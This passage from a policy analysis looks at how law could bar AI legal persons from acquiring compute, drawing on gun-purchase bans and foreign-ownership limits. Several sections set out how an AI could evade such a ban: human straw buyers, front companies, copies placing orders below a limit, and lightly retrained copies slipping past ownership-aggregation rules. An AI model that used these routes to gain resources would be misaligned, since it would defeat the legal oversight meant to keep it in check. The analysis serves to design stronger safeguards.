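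These estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of what looks like better software may have worked only because the computers were larger. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Tadepalli cites an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale.

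If this pattern continued, an AI with a small, fixed stock of chips would miss most of the benefit of new algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because those were the computers they planned to build. An AI legal person barred from acquiring compute would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that work on small computers.

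### What a fixed allowance buys each year

Even a fixed allowance becomes more useful over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, cites several estimates of how fast the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance is falling. Cottier and colleagues found that prices may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Erol and colleagues found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on AIME, another mathematics benchmark. If prices fell 10-fold a year, a fixed budget would buy 10 times as much work at the same level after one year and 100 times as much after two.

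These figures measure cost in money, and part of the saving comes from newer and cheaper hardware, which would not help an AI that had to keep its old chips. Tadepalli uses an estimate from *The Price of Progress* that removes the effect of better hardware. For open models at a fixed level on a science benchmark, the cost fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, an AI with the same chips for two years could do about ten times as much work, rather than a hundred times.

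The estimates cover different benchmarks and periods, so comparing them does not precisely measure hardware's contribution. Still, a cap on chips would probably hold an AI back more than a cap on spending. All of these estimates concern running a model at a given level of performance, so they do not show how capable a new model the AI could train.

An AI legal person could benefit from these software gains without making them itself. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. An AI with one such card could become more capable each year by downloading a better model, while companies with far more compute did the research.

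### Improvement inside companies

Those companies already use AI for much of this research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August the figure was 26%.

METR's results suggest that this proportion will keep rising. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has sped up. Tadepalli cites a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 from the same release, and Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. They also report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 the best systems could complete only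 tasks lasting seconds. Progress is uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

This faster growth does not fit well with the model in which time horizons grow in proportion to compute, because Epoch AI does not report a similar acceleration in training compute. Better software and AI research labour may explain some of the difference, although METR has also changed its tasks. The tests show that AI systems can supply more of the labour in AI research, but they do not measure how much progress that labour would produce without more experiments.

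A ban on purchases by AI legal persons would not affect this research, because the companies, not their AI systems, buy or rent the chips. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI could generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses to do a day of human research. This gives about 20 million researchers, though they allow for this being ten times too high or too low.

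The ban could still affect the balance of power between AI legal persons and everyone else. Suppose an AI started with as much compute as a leading company and could buy no more. If the company's compute grew fivefold each year, the AI would have a twenty-fifth as much after two years, and it would fall behind even while its own abilities improved. This would make people safer only if they kept control of the companies' systems, because the ban would not apply to a dangerous system developed inside a company, which would already have access to the company's chips.

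### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

These models assume that AI systems will work on improving AI. People usually expect them to choose to do so because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would also have a reason to hold back, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. For example, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers could create a powerful competitor that wanted the same chips for something else.

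Critics asked whether this argument applies to an AI that modifies itself instead of building a successor. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replied that the modified system might also have different goals. It would then want to keep its new goals, so it would not change itself back. An AI might avoid this if it could predict the change just before it happened and stop, but Salib was not sure it could.

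On a Lawfare podcast, Salib said that self-improvement should be less dangerous if AI systems come to understand this risk before they can improve themselves. If they gained the ability first, they might go ahead without seeing the risk. An AI that had learned to pass on its goals reliably would also have little reason to hold back.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever they want. Salib's argument does not refute this for every system. If many AI systems exist, those that care least about preserving their goals might improve themselves first and overtake the cautious ones.

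An AI's reluctance to train a successor would also matter less inside a company, because the company makes that decision. Anthropic's systems already do a good deal of AI research under human direction, whether or not they would choose to do it on their own.

Salib's argument is weakest for improvements that come from more compute, which a ban on buying compute would restrict most directly. With more chips, an AI could run faster or make more copies of itself without changing its goals. It might therefore willingly obey a duty not to train a successor but still want to buy a data centre.

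## What firearms law shows about banning a class of buyers

An AI legal person barred from buying a data centre would be in much the same position as an American barred from having a gun because of a felony conviction. Since 1968, US federal law has barred several classes of people from having firearms while leaving them free to own almost anything else. Few existing laws are closer to an asset-class ban, and this one is old enough for researchers to have counted refusals, prosecutions and deaths.

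### From the shop counter to the refusal

Most of the rules are in section 922 of title 18 of the US Code, *Unlawful acts*. Section 922(g) bars felons, drug addicts, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and several other classes from buying or possessing any firearm. Section 922(d) bars anyone from selling or handing over a gun to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, belongs to a prohibited class.

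A seller who asks no questions will seldom know or suspect anything, so the law makes licensed dealers ask. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Abramski v. United States* (2014), described the procedure:

1. The buyer comes to the shop in person. The exceptions are narrow, mainly for people whom state officials have already vetted.
2. The dealer examines photo identification and takes down the buyer's name, age and address.
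3. The buyer fills in Form 4473, which lists the disqualifying facts and asks whether any apply. It also asks whether the buyer is the "actual transferee/buyer". A knowingly false answer is a felony.
4. The dealer submits the buyer's details to a national database, NICS, which searches for a disqualifying record.
5. The dealer keeps the paperwork, so that police who recover a gun at a crime scene can trace it. If one person buys several handguns within five days, the dealer must report it.

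If the search turns up a disqualifying record, the dealer may not complete the sale. Usually nothing else happens to the buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018) followed one year's refusals through the system:

| Stage, fiscal year 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Federal background checks | 8,606,286 |
| Refused sales | 112,090 |
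| Refusals that field offices received for investigation | 12,710 |
| Federal prosecutions by June 2018 | 12 |

The checks blocked about 1.3% of sales, and prosecutors brought charges over roughly one in 9,300 of those blocked. Prosecutors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that these cases take a lot of work and may do less for public safety than other gun cases. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which investigates blocked sales, generally referred cases to prosecutors only when there were aggravating circumstances, such as a record of violent felonies. State prosecutors also said it was hard to prove that buyers knew the law barred them.

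The federal number is tiny because of priorities as much as difficulty. Ten of the thirteen states GAO examined did not investigate or prosecute refusals either, but one of the other three reported about 1,900 referrals and 470 convictions in 2017. After the audit, ATF considered sending a warning letter to every refused buyer whose case it did not fully investigate. It decided the costs outweighed the benefits, and in 2019 began passing data on refusals to state intelligence centres instead.

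The federal system therefore works mainly by blocking sales, and seldom punishes the people it blocks. This is encouraging for a ban on AI buyers, because they would be hard to punish. But a refused human has to travel to another shop and sign another form, whereas an AI could send orders to every chip seller at once and learn from the refusals which details to change. Chip sellers would have to share their refusals so that each would know when others had already turned the AI away.

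### Straw purchases

A background check doesn't screen the real buyer if someone else takes it for them. In a straw purchase, a person with a clean record fills in the form, pays with the real buyer's money and then hands over the gun. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues note, citing ATF's data on trafficking investigations, that straw buyers are the second most common source of crime guns (*A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, 2026). Investigations cover only schemes that someone noticed, so the true ranking is uncertain.

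In the leading case, Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. The uncle sent him a cheque for $400 with the name of the gun written on it. Abramski ticked the box saying he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and delivered the pistol. Both men could lawfully own guns, but a court still gave Abramski five years' probation for the false statement.

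Abramski appealed, arguing that the statute never mentions straw purchasers. It regulates sales to a "person" or "transferee", which he took to mean whoever stood at the counter. SCOTUSblog's *Abramski v. United States* records that the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority held that the "person" is whoever actually pays for the gun and will end up with it. On Abramski's reading, it reasoned, dealers would be checking the identity and criminal record of a go-between. The rule requiring buyers to appear in person would also be pointless, because a buyer could easily send someone else. And the paperwork would lead police to someone who might know almost nothing about the real buyer. In one case the Court cited, a straw buyer had bought assault rifles that later turned up among Mexican gang members, and knew the customer only as "El Mano".

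The drafters of an asset-class ban could avoid much litigation by defining the buyer as whoever will control the asset. The question remained unsettled in American gun law for 46 years, until the Supreme Court decided it 5–4.

A compute ban would also need to address gifts. Form 4473 treats a person who buys a gun as a genuine gift as the actual buyer. If a compute ban copied only that rule, a sympathetic human could buy chips and give them to an AI. Section 922(d) closes this gap for guns by forbidding anyone to hand over a gun, even for free, to a person they know is in a prohibited class.

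Until 2022 federal prosecutors mostly had to charge straw buyers with lying on the form. Congress then made straw purchasing itself a crime, under section 932 of title 18, and firearms trafficking a separate crime, under section 933. Both carry up to 15 years in prison in ordinary cases. Section 932 applies to someone who buys a gun for another person while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the other person is in a prohibited class or plans a serious crime. It would not have covered Abramski's purchase, because his uncle was eligible to own a gun, so the false-statement offence still covers more straw purchases than section 932 does.

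The knowledge requirement is a serious weakness when the real buyer is an AI. A human who takes a well-paid purchasing job from a stranger online may have no idea that the stranger is an AI. If the human neither knew nor had reason to suspect it, an offence modelled on section 932 would not cover them. The form's question is harder to evade, because people know when they are buying for someone else with that party's money, even if they don't know who it is. A compute seller could similarly ask, "Are you buying this for yourself, and if not, for whom?" A false answer would then be an offence even if the buyer never learned that they were acting for an AI.

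### Control without title

Gun law also covers a person who gives up ownership of a gun but keeps control over what happens to it. Lawyers call this constructive possession, meaning power over an object that someone else is holding. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what happens to guns in government custody when their lawful owner becomes a felon and can't have them back. Tony Henderson asked for his guns to go to a third party, and the Court had to decide whether arranging that transfer would itself be a form of possession.

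The justices ruled unanimously for Henderson, according to SCOTUSblog's *Henderson v. United States*. A court may approve the transfer of a felon's guns if the recipient will not let the felon use them or direct their use. In a passage quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2015), the justices add that a practical way to ensure this is to give the guns to an independent dealer to sell on the open market.

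The Henderson test is the best existing answer to the problem of drafting a rule that covers control. An AI legal person that sold its chips to a friendly company but still chose the jobs they ran would fail the test, no matter who held title. The test does not depend on votes or shares, and it would apply even if the AI owned nothing.

Taken literally, though, the test would cover too much. Anyone who rents processing time directs the use of the chips during the rental, so an AI that rented just enough compute to keep running would be in constructive possession of it. The test would need a threshold, such as control over more than a set amount of compute. Gun law has no comparable threshold to copy, because it bars felons from having even a single firearm.

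The court's remedy is also weaker for chips. Once a dealer sells a felon's guns to strangers, the felon has lost them for good, but a cloud company that bought an AI's chips could rent them back to the AI.

### Whether refusing sales reduces violence

California's experience is an unusually direct test of banning a new class of buyers. In 1991 the state began refusing handguns to people recently convicted of certain violent misdemeanours, which are less serious crimes than felonies. *Subsequent criminal activity among violent misdemeanants who seek to purchase handguns* (Wintemute, Wright and colleagues, 2001) compared 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state refused that year with 787 similar people who had bought handguns in 1989 and 1990, before the rule changed. The study tracked arrests for three years.

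After adjustment for age, sex and criminal history, the buyers were 29% more likely to be arrested for a gun or violent crime (95% confidence interval 4% to 60%). There was no clear difference in arrests for other crimes. We would expect this pattern if the guns themselves mattered, because a group that was simply more criminal should have had more arrests of every kind. But the groups applied in different years, so changes in policing or crime could account for part of the gap, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect.

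The benefit did not show up in the state's death rates. *California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2019) studied the new prohibition together with another change that year, which extended background checks to nearly all gun sales. It compared California with a weighted mix of other states, drawn from a pool of 32, whose earlier death rates had followed a similar path. It found no net change in firearm homicides over the next ten years. Firearm suicides fell, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount.

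The two results are compatible because refusing a gun to a violent person can make that person less dangerous without visibly changing the death rate of a state with about thirty million people. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues suggest other reasons why the rate didn't visibly change: incomplete records, patchy compliance, and prohibitions so narrow that they missed many dangerous people.

Extending background checks to nearly all sales was an attempt to close the largest gap in the federal system, which requires checks only from licensed dealers. A private owner must not knowingly sell a gun to a felon, but need not find out whether the buyer is one. Charbonneau and colleagues cite survey estimates that between 28% and 43% of guns change hands outside licensed dealers.

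Several later studies of states that closed this gap have also found little:

- Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states*, looked at Colorado, Delaware, Oregon and Washington. In the three states where their model fitted well, firearm homicide rates differed from the expected rates by only 0.09 to 0.18 per 100,000 people a year, which they could not distinguish from normal variation.
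- Charbonneau and colleagues added Vermont and turned to robberies and assaults with guns, which are far more common than killings. The average estimated change was 0.5 more gun robberies per 100,000 people, with an interval from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more.
- *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that total firearm deaths under background-check laws were 1.02 times what they would otherwise have been, from the fifth year after the law began. The 95% interval ran from 0.94 to 1.11.

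These findings don't rule out an effect from wider checks. The estimates for robbery are especially imprecise. Charbonneau and colleagues' figures imply an average of around 30 gun robberies per 100,000 people, so their interval includes a fall of almost a third. Charbonneau and colleagues also cite four studies, each comparing many states over time, that found fewer homicides where checks were wider.

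The research organisation RAND (2026) has finished a ten-year review of this literature. The final edition covers 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun law, up from 67 studies in the first. According to We Are The Mighty, a website about military life, RAND found moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce firearm homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides. Earlier editions also found that gun bans connected with domestic violence may reduce gun violence, as The Trace (2024) reported. On many questions, RAND found too little evidence to judge. Its *Improving Gun Policy Science* attributes this to methodological difficulties and scarce research, and warns against reading it as a finding of no effect.

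One likely reason for the weak results is that many people ignore the wider rules. In a 2019 national survey that Charbonneau and colleagues cite, 22% of gun owners in states that require checks on every sale had obtained their latest gun without one. They also cite research that found the number of checks rose in Delaware after a new law took effect, but showed no overall change after new laws in Colorado and Washington. It should have risen there too if private sellers had started complying. Another likely reason is that checks on new sales don't affect the guns people already own. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) put the number of privately owned guns in the United States between 265 million and 393 million.

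The last problem would be smaller for AI legal persons if a ban were in place before any existed, because none would already own chips. But a rule that bound only manufacturers and large cloud companies would still let an AI buy used chips from other sellers, such as a bankrupt start-up that didn't know about the ban.

### Permits before purchase

Laws that require buyers to get a permit before buying a gun have a better record. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel 2024) compared 48 states and found lower firearm homicide rates in states that required permits, but not in states with only universal checks. Charbonneau and colleagues cite studies in which firearm homicides fell after states adopted licensing and rose after states repealed it, with Connecticut and Missouri as the main examples. RAND is more confident in its latest review than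 in earlier ones that permits may reduce homicides, though it still rates the evidence as limited.

States that adopt permits may differ in other ways from states that don't, and nobody has isolated what makes permits work. Charbonneau and colleagues mention the rigour of the application process as one possibility.

Permits have a further advantage over background checks when the buyer is an AI. A background check lets a sale go ahead unless it finds a bad record, and a new AI has no record, nor does a company it has just set up. Under a permit system, that buyer would get nothing until it had shown who it was. Permits would burden every human and company that wanted chips, so a sensible law would probably require them only for large quantities.

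### Home-made guns

A person who can't buy a gun can try to make one. Over the past decade, companies have sold kits of nearly finished parts that customers could assemble at home, with no background check, serial number or record of sale. The gun-safety group Giffords reports that the industry maintained that California's laws covered only assembled firearms and completed frames or receivers, the core parts that hold the rest together. The California Department of Justice has taken sellers to court over what it called "skip-the-background-check products and services", and accuses them of not telling customers that using some of the products as intended would be a crime. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some of these kits as firearms, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

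The kits let buyers avoid the background check, but generally not the prohibition itself. Section 922(g) forbids possession as well as purchase, so a felon who assembles a pistol at home has usually still broken the law. A compute ban that covered only buying would lack this protection. An AI could commission its own chips from a factory, or connect hardware it already had, without buying anything on the list.

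Advanced chips are much harder to make than pistols. They require plants that cost billions of dollars and machines that only a few companies supply, so an AI legal person could hardly make them unnoticed. A closer parallel to a gun kit is a large pile of ordinary components, none of which is on the list by itself. For decades, export-control officials have faced the problem of deciding what to list. Better software can also substitute for hardware that an AI may not buy. If software improvements roughly triple the work the same chips can do every year, as one estimate for open models suggests, an AI can gain the equivalent of more hardware without a purchase that a seller could refuse.

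### Changes to the prohibited classes

Courts have a large say in who counts as too dangerous to own a gun, and the question is constantly disputed. In 2022 the Supreme Court began requiring gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states cited that standard when it ruled against California's background checks for ammunition, CalMatters reported.

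Other changes have made it easier for some people to have guns again. Under a 2025 California bill, the state's felony ban would not apply to specified nonviolent convictions from other states, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 1078*. In March 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule that took back from ATF the power to restore an individual's gun rights, which ATF had been unable to use since 1992 because Congress would not fund it.

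These disputes arise because Americans have a constitutional right to bear arms and the bans are exceptions to it. An AI legal person would have no comparable right to chips unless a court or legislature gave it one. This is a reason to write the ban into the same statute that creates legal personhood for AI.

A power to restore rights would be harder to design for AI. A felon who has stayed out of trouble for twenty years is recognisably the same person, so the record is some evidence of future conduct. An AI's developers can retrain it in a week, so any exemption for a well-behaved AI would have to cover one fixed version and lapse when the weights changed.

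The classes of people barred from buying guns are also only a rough guide to who is dangerous. According to *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime*, 17% of legal buyers in California have criminal records that do not disqualify them, and these buyers are considerably more likely than others to commit violent crimes later. A ban on AI legal persons would be an even rougher guide, because it would cover an AI legal person that only looks for prime numbers but not an AI without legal status that runs a company's purchasing department.

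### Bodies, copies and prison

The federal system depends on a human buyer having a single body. The buyer has to appear at the shop with a face that matches a photograph, and the state can imprison them. An AI legal person has no such body. If the law required it to register before it could own property, an honest AI could show the seller its registration number, but one that meant to evade the ban would pose as a human or a company. The seller would therefore have to establish that the real buyer was a human or an eligible company. A human appearing in person would not prove this, because that person could be buying for an AI.

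It is hard to say how much one buyer has bought when the buyer can be copied. Gun dealers must report several handgun sales to one person within five days, a rule that works because each person is a single buyer. Forty copies of an AI could each place an order below the legal limit. A workable rule would have to count all copies of a system, and perhaps all systems that share its goals, as one buyer. Sellers would also need a way to tell that two customers were the same AI.

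Punishment would fall mostly on humans. A court could fine an AI legal person, confiscate its property or order its deletion, but Salib and Goldstein's model suggests that these threats would do little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. The prospect of 15 years in prison could still deter the human straw buyers an AI needs.

How well that would work depends on how often prosecutors bring cases and how much an AI can pay. GAO's figures show few prosecutions, but they mostly cover people who failed a background check, and straw buyers pass theirs. A person who buys a $400 pistol for someone else can't expect a large fee, but someone who places a $40 million chip order for an AI could make more from that one deal than from a lifetime of work.

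A leaky ban is less of a failure for compute than for guns. One pistol is enough to kill someone, so a felon has to evade the law only once. An AI would probably need thousands of chips to train a powerful successor. If it needed 10,000 and used straw buyers who each bought ten, that would take 1,000 purchases. If each purchase had an independent 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the AI would complete them all about once in 23,000 attempts.

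The calculation holds only if each purchase is small. A front company that ordered all 10,000 chips at once, as smugglers have done to evade export controls, would give the seller only one chance to notice.

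## What fixed limits on foreign ownership show

An AI legal person that could not lawfully buy 10,000 chips might instead buy shares in a company that already owned them. A ban would therefore need a rule on how much of a data-centre company AI systems may hold. The United States has long had rules like this to keep foreigners from controlling its broadcasters, nuclear reactors and airlines:

| Asset | Test in the statute |
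|---|---|
| Broadcast licences | Foreigners may hold at most 20% of the company with the licence, or 25% of its American parent company unless the regulator allows more |
| Nuclear reactors | Foreigners may not own, control or dominate the company with the licence; the statute gives no percentage, and since 2024 it has exempted owners from many friendly countries |
| Airlines | Americans must have at least 75% of the votes, the presidency, two thirds of the board and other managing officers, and "actual control" |

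Officials in all three fields have had to judge who controls a company in addition to applying a percentage limit, even though the limit looks like a bright-line rule that depends on a fixed fact and leaves no room for judgment.

### Votes and money at Fox

The broadcasting limits date from the Communications Act of 1934. Section 310(b), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions*, applies the 20% limit to stock that foreigners vote or own "of record" (in their own names). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, can waive the 25% limit on parent companies.

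Rupert Murdoch became an American citizen in 1985, shortly before buying the six television stations that became the core of the Fox network. He held 76% of the votes in the company that owned them. News Corp., his Australian company, held the other 24%, just inside the limit on foreign ownership. But News Corp. had supplied 99% of the equity, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Fox TV violated federal law, may merit waiver, FCC finds*. A later FCC decision put Murdoch's own investment at $760,000, with a fixed return of 12%, or $91,200 a year, however much the stations earned.

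The New York chapter of the NAACP, a civil-rights group, complained that the arrangement was illegal, and the FCC began an investigation in 1993. Taylor's *Witch-Hunt or Whitewash?* recounts Fox's argument that the 25% limit covered only shares owned of record, not money that carried no control. Fox complied if ownership was measured by votes, but its foreign equity was almost four times the limit. FCC staff proposed making News Corp. cut its equity from 99% to 25%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Likely to Delay Vote on Fox Proposal* (1995).

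The commissioners found in 1995 that News Corp.'s stake exceeded the limit, but they let the company keep it. They also decided unanimously that Fox had not deceived them, The Independent reported. One commissioner, Quello (1995), wrote that who held the equity was "immaterial" because Murdoch controlled the votes.

Votes were probably a good guide to who controlled Fox, because Murdoch also controlled News Corp. They would be a worse guide if an AI legal person supplied 99% of a data-centre company's money and a human held 76% of the votes. The human might vote the way the AI wanted so that the AI would keep funding the company.

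The FCC has since become more willing to make exceptions. Until 2013 the 25% limit worked as a cap for broadcasters, but the FCC then agreed to consider larger stakes case by case, according to *Section 310(b)(4) Petitions* (2014), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In 2015 it let the music company Pandora, which owned a radio station in South Dakota, exceed 25% foreign ownership. That decision set another fixed limit, because Pandora would need new permission before its total foreign ownership passed 49.99%, according to Foster Garvey's *The Road Map for Potential Foreign Investors in Broadcast Stations*.

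The latest rule, the FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (April 2026), codifies, among other things, the existing policy on which company in a chain of owners counts as the controlling American parent. An AI legal person that invested through several companies would raise the same question.

### Ownership and control of reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not license a reactor to a company that it "knows or has reason to believe" is foreign owned, controlled or dominated. Congress wrote this restriction in the early Cold War, when few countries besides the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear technology. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2020), which opposes the restriction, said that it treated Canadian and North Korean investors alike.

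The NRC's guidance defines control as a foreigner's power to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations, whether or not the foreigner uses that power. No foreign stake is small enough to rule out control automatically. According to an NRC staff paper (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2016), officials also look at the company's governance, contracts and finances, and at the citizenship of its key employees.

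The scale of foreign ownership has one fixed point, at the top. An American company and a French one, EDF, owned nearly equal shares of UniStar, which was planning a reactor called Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland. In November 2010 EDF bought out its partner and became UniStar's sole owner. UniStar offered to give a committee of American directors exclusive power over the matters that the law required Americans to control.

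In *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012), judges on the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board refused the licence without deciding whether the committee would work. Congress had forbidden foreign ownership, control *or* domination. The judges reasoned that if a wholly foreign-owned company could get a licence by giving up control, the ban on ownership would mean nothing. Common Dreams (2013) reported that the commissioners declined in March 2013 to review the decision.

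Desai and Schroeder (2016), in *U.S. Nuclear Foreign Ownership Policy Ready for a Refreshed Interpretation*, criticised the resulting line between 99% and 100% because an owner with 99% has almost as much power as one with 100%, yet only the full owner is automatically ineligible. They found that some commissioners were willing to accept 100% foreign ownership through an American subsidiary, while others would accept no more than 50%.

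At the South Texas Project, the NRC's staff worried about a much smaller stake, the roughly 10% that the Japanese company Toshiba owned in the firm applying to build two reactors. The American company NRG Energy owned the rest, but Toshiba was the only source of financing. The staff concluded that this gave Toshiba "significantly more power than is reflected by this ownership stake", according to Power Magazine. Applying the same statute, the NRC's judges disagreed and ruled for the applicant in April 2014, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Public Release of Partial Initial Decision)* (2014).

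The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lifted the limits on foreign ownership of reactors for owners from India and the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still find that a licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. Its *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) added the exemption to its regulations, effective 7 July 2026. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) counts 37 eligible countries, subject to exclusions based on sanctions.

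A ban on acquisitions by AI legal persons would at first be as indiscriminate as the old nuclear restriction. Legislators could later exempt systems from approved developers. But a good developer may still produce a dangerous system, so the NRC's separate safety finding would be worth copying.

### Virgin America and actual control

The airline statute is the most explicit about control. Congress added the words "actual control" in 2003, but the Department of Transportation was already applying that test and cites its own orders from as early as 1989. The department looks at all the circumstances to decide whether a foreigner has a substantial ability to influence the airline. Foreigners are also limited to 49% of an airline's total equity, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American*. The statute's wording was unchanged when a copy of the U.S. Code was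 last checked in April 2026.

Virgin America applied to fly in December 2005 with an ownership structure that exactly met the voting limit. VAI Partners, an American investment company, held 75% of the votes, and the British entrepreneur Richard Branson's Virgin Group and two of its executives held the other 25%. One of the executives, Frances Farrow, had only 100 of the airline's 962,143 shares, but each carried about 1,545 votes, which gave her 13.6% of the total.

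The Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) tentatively rejected the application. The Department first examined where VAI's money came from. Most of it came from hedge funds with owners in the Cayman Islands or with foreign partners. The Department normally classes each layer of ownership as wholly American or wholly foreign, and a partnership with even one foreign partner counts as foreign. VAI was foreign under that test, so the airline failed the 75% requirement.

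The Department's alternative, called multiplying out, is to multiply the percentages down the chain. Suppose AI legal persons own 30% of a fund that owns 40% of a data-centre company, and the limit is 25%. Multiplying out gives them 12% of the company, which is allowed. Under a layer-by-layer test with the same limit, the fund counts as AI-owned, and so does its whole 40% stake. The layer-by-layer test can also be the more lenient one. If AI legal persons own 20% of a fund that owns the entire company, none of the company counts as AI-owned under that test, while multiplying out gives 20%.

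The Department also found that Branson's group controlled the airline, for several reasons:

- It had created the airline, chosen its chief executive and negotiated its aircraft leases before the American investors arrived.
- The airline depended on its loans. Rival airlines put these at about $131.9 million so far, against $10 million from VAI.
- Its loan agreements let it veto certain decisions.
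- The licence to use the Virgin name restricted how the airline could do business.

Virgin America complained that the Department had not properly considered its arguments, but it also offered to remove the vetoes, replace the chief executive, reduce Virgin's seats on the board, and put Virgin's shares in a voting trust, where an independent trustee would vote them. The Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) tentatively accepted this with further conditions, such as advance notice of any new loan from Virgin. A flight attendants' union objected that the trust left Virgin with too much influence (Department of Transportation, final order, 2007). The Department cleared the airline in May 2007 and confirmed its American citizenship after another review in 2010 (CAPA, *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds*, 2010).

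Virgin still held a quarter of the equity after these changes. They mostly affected who could make or block decisions, which a limit on shares would not have measured.

The FCC used its discretion to excuse a company that was over a limit, while the Department of Transportation could use its own to stop a company that appeared to be within one. The power to stop a company would matter more for AI, because a capable system could arrange its holdings to fit any published percentage. A power to grant exceptions would give the system a reason to lobby.

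### Delay, investment and safety

These judgments take time. Virgin America waited about 17 months for approval, and UniStar's opponents raised the issue of foreign ownership almost four years before the judges ruled on it. An AI legal person could rearrange its shareholdings many times while officials studied the first arrangement. A ban would therefore need to stop it from acquiring shares until officials had approved the acquisition, as the airline rules kept Virgin America from flying until it was approved.

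The limits may also discourage useful investment. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the nuclear restriction limited foreign investment, but this is an advocate's judgment, not a measurement. K&L Gates blames the restriction for the end of Calvert Cliffs 3. However, UniStar told the judges that worsening power markets had made it harder to build a financially viable plant, so the law was probably not the only cause. The rules did not restrict American investors, yet NRG said it was dropping out of the South Texas project, according to NIRS's *NRC sends mixed signals*.

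It is even harder to tell whether the limits made anyone safer. The decisions record why officials accepted or refused an owner, but nobody can observe what a refused owner would have done with a reactor or an airline, so the decisions are weak evidence that keeping foreigners out prevented any harm. They do provide good evidence of how people structure companies in response to a percentage limit on ownership.

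### Adding up the holdings of AI copies

Foreign ownership limits apply to the combined holdings of all foreigners, even those who have never met. Suppose a law limits AI ownership of data-centre companies to 25%, and 30 AI legal persons each hold 2% of one company. Eighteen of them began as copies of one model, but six of those have since had some retraining. The other twelve are unrelated systems.

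| Holdings that the law adds together | Largest total | Within a 25% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Yes |
| Those of identical copies | 24% | Yes |
| Those of all versions of one model | 36% | No |
| Those of all AI legal persons | 60% | No |

Together, the 30 AI legal persons could outvote all the human shareholders combined, yet under the first two rules none of them has broken the law. The second rule is particularly easy to evade, because slightly retraining six copies reduces the counted total from 36% to 24%. A law that counted all versions of a model together would have to specify how much retraining makes a new model. Officials would also need access to the weights, or reliable records from the developer, to check which systems were related.

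Human shareholders who want to act together usually have to make an agreement, which investigators can look for. The shipping law in the U.S. Code denies citizenship to a company if a "contract or understanding" lets foreigners direct the majority of its votes. Copies of an AI might not need an agreement, because with the same goals and information they could vote the same way without exchanging a message. Copies with different instructions or memories might disagree, but a regulator could hardly rely on that.

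Adding together the holdings of all AI legal persons, as the foreign ownership laws do for foreigners, avoids having to decide which systems are copies. But it makes unrelated systems compete for the same allowance. Under a 25% limit, only twelve systems could hold 2% each, and a thirteenth could not, however harmless it was. One system could also buy 24% and leave only 1% for the others.

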